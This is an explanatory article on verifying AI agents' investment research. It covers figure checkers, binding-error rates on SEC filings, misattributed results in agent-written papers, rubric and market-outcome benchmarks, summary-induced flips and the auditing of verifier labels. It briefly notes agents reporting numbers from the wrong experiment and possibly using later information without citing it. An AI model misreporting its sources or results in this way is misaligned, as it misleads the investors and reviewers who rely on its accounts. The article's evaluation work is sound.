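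Every such checker also needs a tolerance for rounding. VeriFin allows half a unit in the last place that the filing reports, or $0.5 million for a figure in whole millions. *FinGround* (2026), which recomputes figures from text and tables using 47 formula templates, allows 0.5%, so a computed total of $40 billion could be wrong by $200 million and still pass. A tolerance that is too strict rejects correct figures. FinVerify's published formula sets τ at 0.01% of whichever is largest: the expected value, the stated value or 1. If sales grew by 0.83% and a memo rounded this to 0.8%, the expected ratio would be 0.0083 and the stated one 0.008. The gap of 0.0003 exceeds the limit of 0.0001, so the correctly rounded figure would fail. No tolerance can fully separate errors from rounding, because small errors can be the same size as rounding differences. *FinVerBench* (2026) gives the example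 of a 0.5% error in a $100 million item, which is only $0.5 million.

### What an independent authority adds

Guan and colleagues compared FinVerify with an LLM judge on five sets of answers. The precision figures are for accepted answers.

| Test set | Evidence available to FinVerify | FinVerify's precision | Judge's precision | Correct answers FinVerify rejected | Correct answers the judge rejected |
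|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Finance Reasoning | Agent's full record and 10-K tables | 76.7% | 56.4% | 65 | 12 |
| XBRLFiling | Excerpt and full SEC filing | 99.8% | 98.4% | 17 | 247 |
| FinanceBench-67 | Passages and full SEC filing | 87.9% | 69.7% | 6 | 22 |
| FinQA | One passage and table | 89.0% | 85.2% | 46 | 333 |
| TAT-QA | One passage and table | 92.1% | 93.1% | 13 | 338 |

Agent Finance Reasoning is the closest of the five to an investment memo. FinVerify accepted 21 of the 190 wrong answers in it, while the judge accepted 120. FinVerify gave a verdict on 81.2% of the answers and abstained on the rest. But it accepted only 69 of the 167 correct answers, compared with the judge's 155. About a third of the answers it rejected were correct, so an investor could use it to decide what to read closely, but not to discard every answer it rejects. These results may overstate how well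 FinVerify works, because Guan and colleagues derived its five categories from the same wrong answers.

XBRLFiling asks for totals that the researchers removed from financial statements, so a checker can usually look up both the parts and the formula. FinVerify rejected 94 of the 96 wrong numbers and accepted one. The judge accepted only four wrong numbers, but it also rejected almost half of the correct ones. The filed data therefore helped mainly by letting FinVerify confirm correct answers.

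FinVerify caught far fewer errors when it had only a passage and a table, rejecting 25 of 93 wrong numbers on FinQA and 4 of 54 on TAT-QA. If an agent takes a number from the wrong row and calculates correctly with it, the passage may contain nothing that contradicts the result. A filing gives the checker a label for what each number measures and a formula for combining the numbers, neither of which comes from the agent.

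This comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from that independent authority. The test sets contain different kinds of questions, and the judge did not see the full filings or 10-K tables that FinVerify used. A judge with the same documents might do much better. Guan and colleagues also did not test the effect of removing individual protocols.

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six models to three sets of questions, and it accepted no answer known to be wrong in any of the 18 combinations. In some combinations it accepted only ten answers, so its true precision there could be as low as 69%. Its registry of definitions also contains 19 entries made specifically for FinanceBench, one of the three test sets, so VeriFin may do less well on unfamiliar measures.

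VeriFin's advantage over the judge depends on the quality of the original answers and the difficulty of the questions. When GPT-5.5 answered the XBRLFiling questions, the judge accepted only one wrong answer, so VeriFin had little room to improve. On 403 more varied questions about tables and text, the judge accepted 31 of GPT-5.5's wrong answers and VeriFin accepted none, although VeriFin abstained on about a fifth of the questions.

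For the Home Depot memo, a checker could check revenue, profit and debt this way. Comparable sales are harder to check because companies report them outside the financial statements that the XBRL requirement covers. The checker has to rely on the wording of the earnings release and the company's definition. To check whether Home Depot's comparable sales grew faster than Lowe's, the checker needs both companies' definitions, because retailers may differ in when they start counting a new store. If the definitions differ enough to change the ranking, the checker should abstain.

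### How often agents attach a number to the wrong account

Zhu and colleagues measured these errors with 540 questions about 2,163 SEC documents. Their program gives each numerical claim three separate verdicts. The value check asks whether the digits and arithmetic match the source, and the binding check asks whether the number has the entity, concept, period, unit and scope that the claim gives it. The support check asks whether the cited source is authoritative and backs both. The error rate is

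right number, wrong account = (claims that pass on value but fail on binding) / (all scored claims)

Claude Opus 5.5 had 90 such errors in 1,454 scored claims, a rate of 6.2%.

| Agent | Passed on value | Passed on binding | Right number, wrong account | Rate on financial statements | Rate on Form 13F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% | 1.8% | 18.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% | 0.7% | 17.3% |
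| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% | 5.4% | 34.3% |

The agents did much worse on Form 13F, on which large investment managers list their shareholdings. The form's rules affect what its numbers mean, but the agents could not see those rules next to the numbers. For example, managers reported values in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023 and have reported them in dollars since. To find an investment group's total holding, an agent also has to work out which affiliated firms count. On these group questions, fewer than half of each agent's claims passed the binding check, and half of the right-number, wrong-account errors gave one firm's holding as the group's total. These results cover only nine groups, so the exact rates are uncertain.

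Binding errors, in which an agent attaches the right number to the wrong account, made up between 68% and 82% of each agent's failing claims. The scoring rules inflate this share because they also count other mistakes as binding errors. The value check ignores scale, so reading dollars as thousands counts as one. Correct arithmetic that gives the wrong result also counts, and without those cases the share falls to between 54% and 72%.

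The scoring program also made mistakes. After Zhu and colleagues fixed 18 types of fault in it, the share of Claude's claims that passed the binding check rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although the answers had not changed. An analyst's later review suggested that about 20% of the remaining binding failures and about 5% of the passes were wrong. Some of the agents' errors may come from the search rather than the reading. In a separate trial with standard queries, the search tool found all the necessary passages for only 57% of the questions.

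### When the authority is an experiment log

AI agents that write scientific papers make similar mistakes with their own results. These results have no regulatory filing to check against, so a checker has to compare the paper with the experiments' output files. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a benchmark in which nine agents wrote follow-up papers to existing research. An LLM judge had passed only 21 of the 135 papers for research integrity, which could suggest that the agents invented results.

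The researchers examined 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Excluding settings and other numbers that weren't results, they traced 158 to the right experiment and could not trace 53. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimate that about 81% of unsupported numbers are misattributed in this way. One paper reported the baseline's score of 0.9992 as the score of its proposed method. Another reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, which was the number of seconds on a timing line. The other six numbers were missing from the files, though they may be genuine results that the agent never saved.

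A program that searched the files for each number accepted between 87% and 95% of the untraceable ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that uses fixed rules and no language model:

1. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the number in the paper.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the words that identify the entry, such as column headings and file names.
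3. It repeats the comparison with up to ten decoys, which are nearby false values. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
4. It certifies the number if the match scores at least 0.12 and beats every decoy.

If C is the set of words around the number and E the set that identifies the entry, the score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

For example, if C has six words, E has five and they share four, the score is 4 / (√7 × √6), or about 0.62. In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 matched an entry named "half_chain_entropy_bits" with a score of 0.38, so the checker certified it. In another paper, a reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting with a score of only 0.11, so the checker didn't certify it. A human also labeled it "wrong source".

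The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those 85 (92%) were traceable. It achieves this accuracy by leaving most numbers undecided. In a typical paper it would certify only about 23% of the results. Most of the results it didn't certify were traceable too, so someone who treated "not certified" as "false" would usually be wrong.

Claude Opus 5.5, given the paper's text and the three best matches from the files, recognised 95% of the traceable results. But it accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable ones, while the rule-based checker accepted 7. Of the 129 results that the researchers had not used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of these were traceable. A reviewer could accept the numbers that pass both checks and look up the rest.

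The checker may have influenced the human labels, because annotators saw the top three matches from its search, although they could also look at other files. When the main annotator relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the earlier labels, 75% of the labels stayed the same.

Certification also confirms only that the number in the paper matches the experiment log. The agent ran the experiment and its code wrote the log, so the log is less independent than a company's filing. If the code measured the wrong thing, the checker could still certify the result.

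## Judging the analysis and the investment view

Suppose the Home Depot memo passes every check described so far. Its citations support its sentences, and its figures have the right quarter, unit and definition. In it, the agent concludes, "Comparable sales rose 0.8%, so the recovery has begun and the shares are worth buying." The facts don't justify this. One quarter is a short record, and sales could have risen because prices did, or because the same quarter a year earlier was unusually weak. Even a real recovery wouldn't make the shares a good purchase if their price already reflected it. Checking the memo claim by claim would not show that the agent had left these points out.

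Agents do make mistakes of this kind. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, tested stock recommendations from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity. It found recurring financial misconceptions, errors that carried over from one step to the next, and outdated or invented information. Fact-checking mainly addresses the last of these. The paper also found that the models could outperform the market when people guided and supervised them.

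Without a test suite, researchers judge this part of the memo in three ways. They use a rubric to check whether it makes the points an expert would expect, and they compare it with professionals' work to see how similar it is. They also check whether its recommendation made money in the market, although luck can make a bad recommendation profitable or a good one unprofitable.

### Hedge-Bench

*Hedge-Bench* (Cho, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric built from professionals' reasoning. Trata, the company behind the benchmark, arranges phone calls in which two investment analysts discuss a public company they both know, and it records and transcribes each call. The researchers turned these conversations into more than 5,000 tasks and published 102 of them in June 2026. In each task, an agent receives a topic, a short list of themes and a closed set of documents, such as filings, earnings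 calls and news, dated no later than the analysts' call. The agent must take a clear position, answer the strongest evidence against it and cite a file for every claim.

The rubric divides each theme into required moves, the specific points that the answer has to make. One task concerns Iridium, a satellite communications company that uses the L-band radio frequencies. A theme in the task's rubric is why L-band gives Iridium an advantage with military customers, and it has three moves. The agent has to explain that L-band signals get through storms and dense foliage, contrast their reliability with that of high-frequency broadband, and recognise their value to moving vehicles and troops.

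An agent doesn't need every move. For a theme with n moves, the number required is

τ = max(1, min(n − 1, 3))

so the Iridium theme requires two of its three moves, and a theme with four or five moves requires three. An invented theme for the Home Depot memo might be whether the rise in comparable sales marks a recovery. Its four moves could be separating the number of purchases from their average size, comparing the quarter with a weak one a year earlier, comparing Home Depot with Lowe's, and linking sales to house moves. The memo would have to make three of them.

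An LLM judge grades the answer as follows:

1. It reads the files that the agent cited and flags every specific fact it can't find in them.
2. It decides which moves the answer makes, whatever words the agent used. A move that rests on a flagged fact is "tainted" and earns no credit.
3. It looks for at least one passage that reconciles conflicting evidence in a single conclusion.
4. A formula converts these labels into a score. Covering every theme earns 3 points, or 4 with the reconciling passage. Covering at least two themes but not all earns 2, covering one earns 1, and covering none earns 0.

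If the Home Depot memo makes three moves but one relies on an invented growth figure for Lowe's, only two are valid and the memo loses credit for the theme. The rest of the analysis can still earn credit.

Cho and colleagues ran eight models eight times on each task. None got a perfect score in as many as 16% of its attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first and was the only one above 15%. The table gives average coverage for four of the eight:

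| Model | Moves made | Moves made without invented facts | Themes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.8% | 54.9% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.4% | 49.7% | 48.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.9% | 36.9% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 37.6% | 30.5% |

Haiku made almost as many of the required points as GPT-5.5 but lost credit for far more of them because the judge couldn't verify the facts in them. Models did best on valuation, where they could work from figures in the documents, and worst on risk, which calls for more judgement about the future.

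The other four models were Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. The published results don't cover Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3.8 Flash, so they may understate what current agents can do. The low scores also depend on the choice of tasks, because the researchers selected them partly for difficulty. Cho and colleagues give no score for another pair of analysts working from the same documents, so it's hard to tell how much of the gap is poor reasoning and how much is ordinary disagreement between analysts.

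### Is the grading deterministic?

Cho and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for relying on model-judged outputs, which they say introduce noise and circularity. They describe their own grading as deterministic, but only the last of its four steps is. Gemini 3.1 Pro makes the decisions in the other three, and it is also one of the eight models being tested. The researchers set its temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero. This makes its labels more repeatable, but Gemini can still make the same mistake every time.

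The scoring formula can magnify a single mistake by the judge. Suppose an answer covers all three of its themes, includes the reconciling passage and makes exactly the required number of moves in one theme. If the judge misses one of those moves, the theme no longer counts, the score falls from 4 to 2, and the attempt counts as a failure in the headline result. If the judge's output isn't in the expected format, the attempt scores zero.

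The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, placed seventh of the eight models, so it didn't obviously favour itself. It could still have a smaller bias towards its own answers or those of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which tied for third. Regrading the answers with another company's model or comparing the grades with those of human graders would help to settle this, but Cho and colleagues report neither. The judge may also count some true facts as invented, because it checks claims only against the files that the agent cited. It marked at least one claim as invented in 88.7% of Sonnet's attempts and 36.6% of GPT-5.5's.

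The rubrics are also less closely tied to the analysts than they first appear. A language model wrote each rubric in a single pass, and the verification step mainly tested whether the documents could support each move. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a rubric could therefore differ from what the analysts said. Trata holds permanent licences to the conversations, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the conversations contain something AI models lack. Even so, a memo that misses most of the points in its rubric probably does have gaps, but a difference of a few percentage points between two models means little.

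### Where the criteria come from

Hedge-Bench takes its criteria from a single pair of analysts. For *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people wrote criteria directly for 101 research prompts, about 12% of them on business planning and research. One person drafted each prompt and its criteria, a second reviewed them until satisfied, and a third made the final changes. This produced 2,593 weighted criteria, including some with negative weights for likely mistakes. For a question about whether social media has been good for society, a report earns 5 points for covering at least five areas of life and 3 for discussing regulation, but loses 4 for sweeping claims without citations. A report that covers five areas, omits regulation and partly meets the criterion for uncited sweeping claims scores 5 + 0 − 2 = 3.

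The leading agents met less than 68% of the criteria on average, mainly because they missed what the prompt implied or reasoned poorly about what they had found. Experts in designing and evaluating tasks wrote the criteria. They had strong science or engineering backgrounds and worked only on subjects they knew, but they were not necessarily specialists in those subjects. An investor could use such a rubric to check whether the Home Depot memo answers the request, but the rubric's writer might not know to ask whether customers bought more or just paid more.

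Professional reports are another source. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, a JPMorganChase study, Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) collected 100 reports from two research firms on 25 large US companies. They had four agents write reports on the same companies and quarters, following a template taken from each firm's reports. GPT-5 then graded all the reports from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent) on comprehensiveness, coherence, the quality of assumptions and analytical depth. The researchers chose GPT-5 because it agreed with human experts on 80% of paired comparisons, compared with 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 31% for Claude Sonnet 4.

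The first firm's reports averaged 2.84, and the best agent, Google's, averaged 2.31. The gap was wide for coherence (3.00 against 2.20) and depth (3.73 against 3.00), but Google's agent scored slightly higher than the firm on assumptions. All four agents date from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

Researchers disagree about whether published analyst reports are a good standard for judging an agent's work. Cho and colleagues dismiss sell-side research (reports from banks and brokers) as largely marketing. However, *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025) found that the text of such reports helped predict share returns over the next 12 months, even after controlling for the analysts' numerical forecasts. Reports can be both marketing and useful analysis, and the finding suggests that some of their reasoning is worth copying.

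A language model can also write the criteria. In *Herculean*, Peng, Xie and colleagues (2026) had agents write weekly reports and ratings on Microsoft, Tesla, Apple and Nvidia. They gave a model two reference reports and asked it for a rubric of yes-or-no criteria that would separate good reports from bad ones. Another model then judged the agents' reports against the rubric. Nobody checked the criteria by hand, but Peng and colleagues report that a second judge agreed closely with the first. The two judges could agree even if the rubric didn't measure good analysis, and Peng and colleagues warn that both may prefer fluent writing and overlook subtle errors in reasoning.

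### Rubrics from thousands of reports

In *RubricAtlas*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce dependence on any single source. They used language models to extract the questions that recur in 3,079 Chinese financial research reports from 64 institutions, and sorted them into 99 types of research. Each type typically draws on 30 reports. Each question has several required results, and each result has yes-or-no checkpoints.

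For oil and gas producers, one question is what gives the company an advantage over its peers and whether that advantage can last. Fourteen of the 21 reports of this type address it. A good answer has to name the company's strengths with figures, compare them with those of named competitors, and explain what could preserve or erode them. A comparison with the industry average sets the score for that result to zero.

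The score for a result is the share of its checkpoints that the report passes, and the score for a question is the average over its results. Suppose each of the three results has three checkpoints. A report that names the company's strengths fully, compares them only with the industry average and passes one checkpoint on whether they can last scores

(3/3 + 0 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.44

The overall score is a weighted average. Questions that appear in a minority of the professional reports count double, because Wang and colleagues judged them to show more depth.

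Their results show that a rubric depends heavily on the reports behind it. A single professional report covered a median of 54% of the questions for its type. When the researchers kept only the questions from the report on which a task was based, agents' scores rose by 10.5 points on average, and the agents' ranking changed considerably. About ten reports were enough to recover most of the questions and nearly the original ranking. An investor who writes a checklist from one broker report on Home Depot would probably leave out many questions that other reports cover.

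Claude Opus 5.5 came first among ten agents, scoring 59.5 out of 100 from a DeepSeek judge and 50.6 from an OpenAI judge. Its lead over GLM-5.3 was too small to be certain. Even the top agent left out much of the analysis that the rubric required, though how much depends on the judge. The scores did depend on content. When the researchers deleted the passages that answered a question, the DeepSeek judge's average score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21, while adding irrelevant text did not detectably raise scores.

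These scores measure only completeness. A report can pass a checkpoint with a wrong figure or a bad argument, so Wang and colleagues also had both judges look for ten kinds of flaw in facts, evidence and reasoning. The judges agreed well on whether a report contained the required content, with a kappa of 0.71. Their median kappa on the flaws was only 0.16, little better than chance. For the rule about the qualifications in a source, one judge flagged 341 answers and the other flagged 25, with only 8 in common.

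Part of the difference may come from the wording, since a checkpoint requires something specific, such as a named competitor, while a rule against "overstated" claims leaves the judge to decide what counts as overstated. The two judges also used different effort settings. Still, the result suggests that an investor can give more weight to a model's verdict that the Home Depot memo never discusses competition than to its verdict that the discussion is sound.

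### Sound but unusual views

A rubric based on what analysts usually discuss could penalise a memo for originality, though how much depends on whether the conclusion or the reasoning is unusual. Cho and colleagues' reviewers found that analysts mostly agreed on which questions mattered for a company but disagreed about the answers. Hedge-Bench and RubricAtlas mainly score whether the agent addressed the questions, so a memo could recommend selling Home Depot when everyone else is buying and still earn full marks.

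A memo built on an unusual question scores lower. In the Iridium task, a Claude agent noticed that the physical properties of L-band explained why regulators had reserved it for certain services, and that this restriction kept competitors out for 10 to 15 years. The rubric required only the point about reliability. Human evaluators considered some such insights new and worth pursuing, but they earned no extra credit. Cho and colleagues don't deduct points for reasoning outside the rubric, but an agent that spends most of a short memo on such an idea has less room for the reasoning the rubric requires.

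RubricAtlas is somewhat more tolerant because it doubles the weight of questions that only a minority of analysts raise. But it normally drops questions that appear in fewer than three reports, so a question nobody has asked before still gets no credit. In Herculean, a point missing from both reference reports is unlikely to become a criterion.

This matters in investing because a view that everyone shares is often already in the share price. When a memo gets a low rubric score, the checker should therefore examine what it omitted. For example, leaving out the comparison with Lowe's may be reasonable if the memo's argument concerns Home Depot's sales to building contractors. The checker can then ask whether the facts support each premise, whether the conclusion follows, whether the memo answers the best objection, and what evidence would prove it wrong. Because the two judges agreed so poorly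 about flawed arguments, a person should make that assessment for now.

### What market outcomes can show

Scoring reports by market outcomes avoids the problem of taste, since an unusual view that makes money counts as much as a conventional one. It can also give sharply different results from scoring with rubrics. Haque and colleagues checked whether share prices moved in the direction each report's buy or sell signal implied. The table compares the four agents with the first research firm. Forecast error covers items such as revenue and profit, and a lower figure is better.

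| Reports from | Quality score (1–4) | Forecast error | Right direction after 3 months | Right direction after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research firm | 2.84 | 17.1% | 64.5% | 53.3% |
| Google | 2.31 | 23.1% | 72.7% | 61.9% |
| Perplexity | 2.12 | 27.6% | 68.3% | 71.8% |
| OpenAI | 2.02 | 21.5% | 63.3% | 76.9% |
| Grok | 2.02 | 17.5% | 51.4% | 61.8% |

After six months, the firm with the best reports had the worst record, and OpenAI's agent, which tied for the lowest quality score, had the best record. In a test by Peng and colleagues, the agent with the best reports scored 8.82 out of 10 for quality, but following its ratings lost money on average. Across all the agents they tested, they found no reliable relationship between a report's quality and the return on its rating.

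It would be a mistake to conclude that good analysis is useless, because these samples are far too small. Suppose an agent's calls are right 55% of the time, which would be valuable if its gains were about as large as its losses. To distinguish this from a 50% coin toss, a tester might accept a 5% chance of crediting an agent that has no skill and want an 80% chance of recognising one that does. For a one-sided test, these choices correspond to the values 1.645 and 0.842 from the normal distribution. The number of calls required is

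n = [(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]²

n = [(0.8225 + 0.4189) / 0.05]² ≈ 616

An agent that makes one call on Home Depot each quarter would need 154 years to make enough calls. An agent with a 60% hit rate would need about 152 calls, but few investors should expect that much skill. Haque and colleagues had at most 50 reports per agent in this comparison, and they excluded "hold" signals. Even 50 independent calls would leave a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

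Covering more companies helps less than it seems to, because shares tend to rise and fall together. If an agent makes m calls at once and their successes have an average correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent calls. With 30 calls per quarter and a correlation of 0.2 (an assumption), that is about 4.4 independent calls. Reaching 616 would take 35 years instead of the 5 that a simple count suggests.

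A coin toss may also be the wrong comparison. If 60% of shares rise during the test, an agent that always recommends buying will be right 60% of the time without any analysis. In *Signal or Noise in Multi-Agent LLM-based Stock Recommendations?*, Fatouros and Metaxas (2026) therefore compare their commercial system's buy recommendations with random selections of shares and with passive benchmarks. When many agents are tested, some may also pass by chance. Peng and colleagues tested 30 combinations of agent and model. Even if none had any skill, one or two would be expected to pass a test that passes 5% of unskilled agents.

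Company results give quicker and less noisy feedback than share prices. If the memo predicts next quarter's comparable sales, Home Depot's next release will show how far off the prediction was. Haque and colleagues measure a forecast's error as the gap between the predicted and actual values divided by their average size. A revenue forecast of $110 million against an actual $100 million has an error of 10/105, or 9.5%. The research firm's average error on revenue was 10.6%, while the best agent's was 18.7%. An investor could ask the agent to include several such forecasts in every memo, though accurate sales forecasts wouldn't show that the shares are cheap.

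### Look-ahead bias

Testing an agent on past data would quickly provide hundreds of calls, but the agent may have access to information about what happened next, a problem known as look-ahead bias. An agent asked to write a memo as of last February might retrieve an article from May, or its underlying model's training data might include the May results.

Haque and colleagues generated their agents' reports after the professional reports had appeared, and sometimes after the companies had announced their results. They told the agents to use only earlier information, and found that nearly all the citations were to earlier sources. But an agent can read a later article without citing it, so later information could have improved the agents' six-month results. The professional analysts had no such advantage, which makes the comparison in the table less fair to them.

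Peng and colleagues built the date limits into the tools, so a filing became available on the day the company filed it, not the last day of the period it covered. Tesla's report for the quarter ending 31 March 2026 appeared on 22 April, and an agent that saw it on 1 April would have had three weeks' advance knowledge. This method can't remove what a model remembers from training, so the researchers also ran a live test in August and September 2026, after all the models had been released. Fatouros and Metaxas also generated every recommendation live.

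Live tests are less exposed to leaked information, but they are slow. Peng and colleagues' live test produced 36 weekly ratings per run, on four large technology-related shares that often move together. An investor has to choose between a long backtest that may contain leaked information and a live record too short to separate skill from luck. The live record is the better one to keep because it provides more evidence as it grows. The agent's original memos, with their dates and forecasts, should stay unchanged so that nobody can reinterpret them afterwards.

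### Does the recommendation survive a summary?

An investor can also test whether the agent reaches the same view again from the same evidence, which takes minutes and needs no answer key. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, using earnings-call transcripts and the section of quarterly filings in which managers discuss results, for 100 of the largest US companies over three quarters. One model summarised each document in a fixed number of bullet points. A second model read either the full text or the summary and gave probabilities that the document was bearish, neutral or bullish about the shares. They averaged three readings and counted a flip whenever the most likely label changed.

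They also measured smaller shifts in opinion. If pₛ(v) is the probability of label v after reading the source and p_c(v) the probability after reading the summary, the distance between them is

d = ½ Σ |p_c(v) − pₛ(v)|

Suppose the full filing gives 60% bullish, 30% neutral and 10% bearish, and the summary gives 35%, 50% and 15%. The distance is ½(0.25 + 0.20 + 0.05) = 0.25, and the label changes from bullish to neutral.

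The table shows how often the label flipped when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made the decision:

| What the model read the second time | Filings | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 11.0% | 8.8% |
| An ordinary summary by GPT-5.4 mini | 33.0% | 23.9% |
| A summary with instructions to keep caveats and comparisons | 21.3% | 22.2% |
| The better-supported of two such summaries, chosen by an agent that checked the source | 20.3% | 18.5% |

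Summarising therefore changed between a quarter and a third of the recommendations, compared with about a tenth when the model reread the full text. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results with the ordinary summaries, at 29.9% for filings and 25.9% for calls. The investment newsletter klementoninvesting describes the flips as changes from buy to sell or the reverse, but the count also includes moves to and from neutral, which are less serious.

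A summary could be accurate and still cause a flip. Lee and colleagues divided the filings' facts into headlines, context and boilerplate. Context, such as caveats and comparisons, made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the summaries. When the researchers restored the missing context to summaries that had caused a flip, the original decision returned in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added boilerplate or random facts. Lockheed Martin's managers, for example, said in an earnings call that a missile-defence opportunity was fluid and not yet possible to quantify. A summary that mentioned only the opportunity would make the company look more attractive without saying anything false.

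Research agents routinely summarise documents before writing, so the Home Depot memo could go wrong in this way even if every sentence passes a fact check. An investor can have the agent make the recommendation several times from the full filing and several times from its notes. If the answer varies between runs on the full filing, the evidence doesn't determine that model's recommendation, and the memo shouldn't present it with confidence. If the answer is stable with the full filing but changes with the notes, the agent probably left something out, and a reviewer can look for it. Telling the agent to keep caveats is an easy precaution for filings, though it made little difference for earnings calls.

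Consistency can't show that a recommendation is right. A model that rates every company a buy would never flip, and a model that is wrong about retailers could repeat the same error every time. A flip isn't always a mistake either, because the decision based on the full text is only a reference point. Lee and colleagues also tested their source-checking method in a commercial forecasting product, where forecasts based on its summaries matched later returns 8.3% better than forecasts based on the full documents. They withheld the underlying figures, so the gain may be small in absolute terms. If the gain is real, some of the decisions that differed from those based on the full text were better.

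## Testing the verifier itself

Most of the checks described so far rely on a model or a person that can be wrong. If a checker flags three claims in the Home Depot memo, the investor needs to know how many bad claims it usually misses. To find out, someone has to run the checker on claims already labeled correct or incorrect. Experts normally supply those labels, and they also make mistakes, so someone would have to check their labels too.

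A common way around this regress is to measure how often a judge agrees with people. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had 50 paid participants with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI compare ten pairs of AI-written research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual participant 68% of the time, more often than two participants agreed with each other. The judge therefore looks like a reasonable participant, but when people disagree this much, matching them is weak evidence of being right. Published answer keys contain errors too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) lists audits of several well-known benchmarks, including one that found corrections can change the ranking of competing methods.

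### How often experts are right

Huang and colleagues measured experts' accuracy directly while building the test set for their verifier, DeepFact-Eval. They recruited PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management, all of whom had published in the area they would check. Each expert wrote six research questions, and three research systems generated reports on them. Each expert then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, which implies that there were only five experts.

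The researchers sampled 40 claims per report, favouring those that were central to the argument or that an automatic checker flagged as doubtful. A quarter of the claims the experts labelled were hidden checks, for which the researchers already knew the correct label. The experts knew that these checks existed and that their full pay depended on passing them, but not which claims they were.

To make most of these checks, the researchers took a real sentence from a report and introduced an error. One sentence put antibiotic resistance genes at about one per 1,000 bacterial cells, and the altered version said one per 300. Another sentence listed persistence among several factors behind language learners' listening scores, and the altered version made it the primary factor. For the remaining checks, they chose narrow factual claims and confirmed that the cited sources supported them. When the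 experts later saw how the checks were made, they agreed with 99.3% of the labels.

Working alone, the experts labelled only 60.8% of the known-answer checks correctly. This figure is hard to interpret because most of the checks are unsupported claims. The researchers aimed for four unsupported claims to every supported one, so marking every claim "unsupported" would score 80%. In the final test set, 120 of the 143 checks are planted errors, and the same strategy would score 84%. Both scores assume that "contradictory" and "inconclusive" count as unsupported, as they do when Huang and colleagues compare verifiers. If the experts had to choose the exact label, a constant guess would score less.

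So the experts probably did worse than a rule that involves no checking. They had reason to expect most claims to be sound, since only 27% of the test claims without planted errors were unsupported. But users of a verifier need to know what share of errors it misses, which overall accuracy does not show.

The published figures imply that the experts missed between 28% and 47% of the 120 planted errors. They got 87 of the 143 checks right. If they accepted all 23 supported claims, they caught 64 planted errors and missed 56. If they wrongly rejected all 23, they caught 87 and missed 33. Even a 28% miss rate makes one expert's unaided label a weak basis for testing a verifier.

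Adding a second expert may not help much. In a pilot, Huang and colleagues found that a difficult claim could take hours and that people's attention declined over long sessions. Annotators from a related field were slower and made more mistakes. They often deferred to the first annotator, which increases agreement without making the labels more accurate.

### Audit-then-Score

Huang and colleagues' solution is to let verifiers dispute the labels. Their protocol, Audit-then-Score, is easiest to follow with a real dispute. SciFact, the set of scientific claims on which they also tested DeepFact-Eval, includes the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. They reviewed this dispute without running the whole protocol on SciFact, but the steps would be:

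1. The benchmark starts with a label and a reason for it. SciFact labels the claim supported, because a study found no convincing link between common variants of the gene and breast cancer.
2. The verifier under test, called the challenger, judges the claim for itself. DeepFact-Eval decided that it was false.
3. Because the labels differ, the challenger submits its evidence. DeepFact-Eval pointed to research showing that some rare variants raise the risk.
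4. An auditor compares the two arguments and chooses the stronger. The reviewer sided with DeepFact-Eval, because the study's finding covered only common variants and the claim covered the whole gene.
5. The benchmark adopts the new label, and only then does the challenger receive its score.

Under the usual method, the verifier would lose a point for a correct answer. The protocol also makes the expert's job easier. Amazon Science's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* explains that an expert working from scratch must find and interpret the evidence, while an auditor can concentrate on comparing two cases.

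In the main study, the experts' own labels formed the first version of the benchmark, and the experts then audited three successively stronger agents, one per round. The experts' accuracy on the known-answer checks rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. After the last round, at most 13 labels were wrong, so the experts were missing no more than 11% of the planted errors. The initial labelling took about two thirds of their time, and the final round took less than 6%.

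### Whether auditors defer to the model

An auditor might accept a challenge because it is well written rather than correct. To test this, Huang and colleagues compared the experts' labels before and after an audit. The figures below are shares of all the known-answer checks, and they match the accuracy of the first audit round.

| Before the audit | Expert right afterwards | Expert wrong afterwards |
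|---|---|---|
| Expert wrong, agent right | 22.4% | 5.6% |
| Expert right, agent wrong | 13.3% | 2.8% |
| Both right | 44.8% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 0% | 11.2% |

The experts accepted four fifths of the corrections they needed. When they were right and the agent was wrong, it misled them about one time in six. Experts who simply copied the agent's labels would have scored about 73% instead of 80%.

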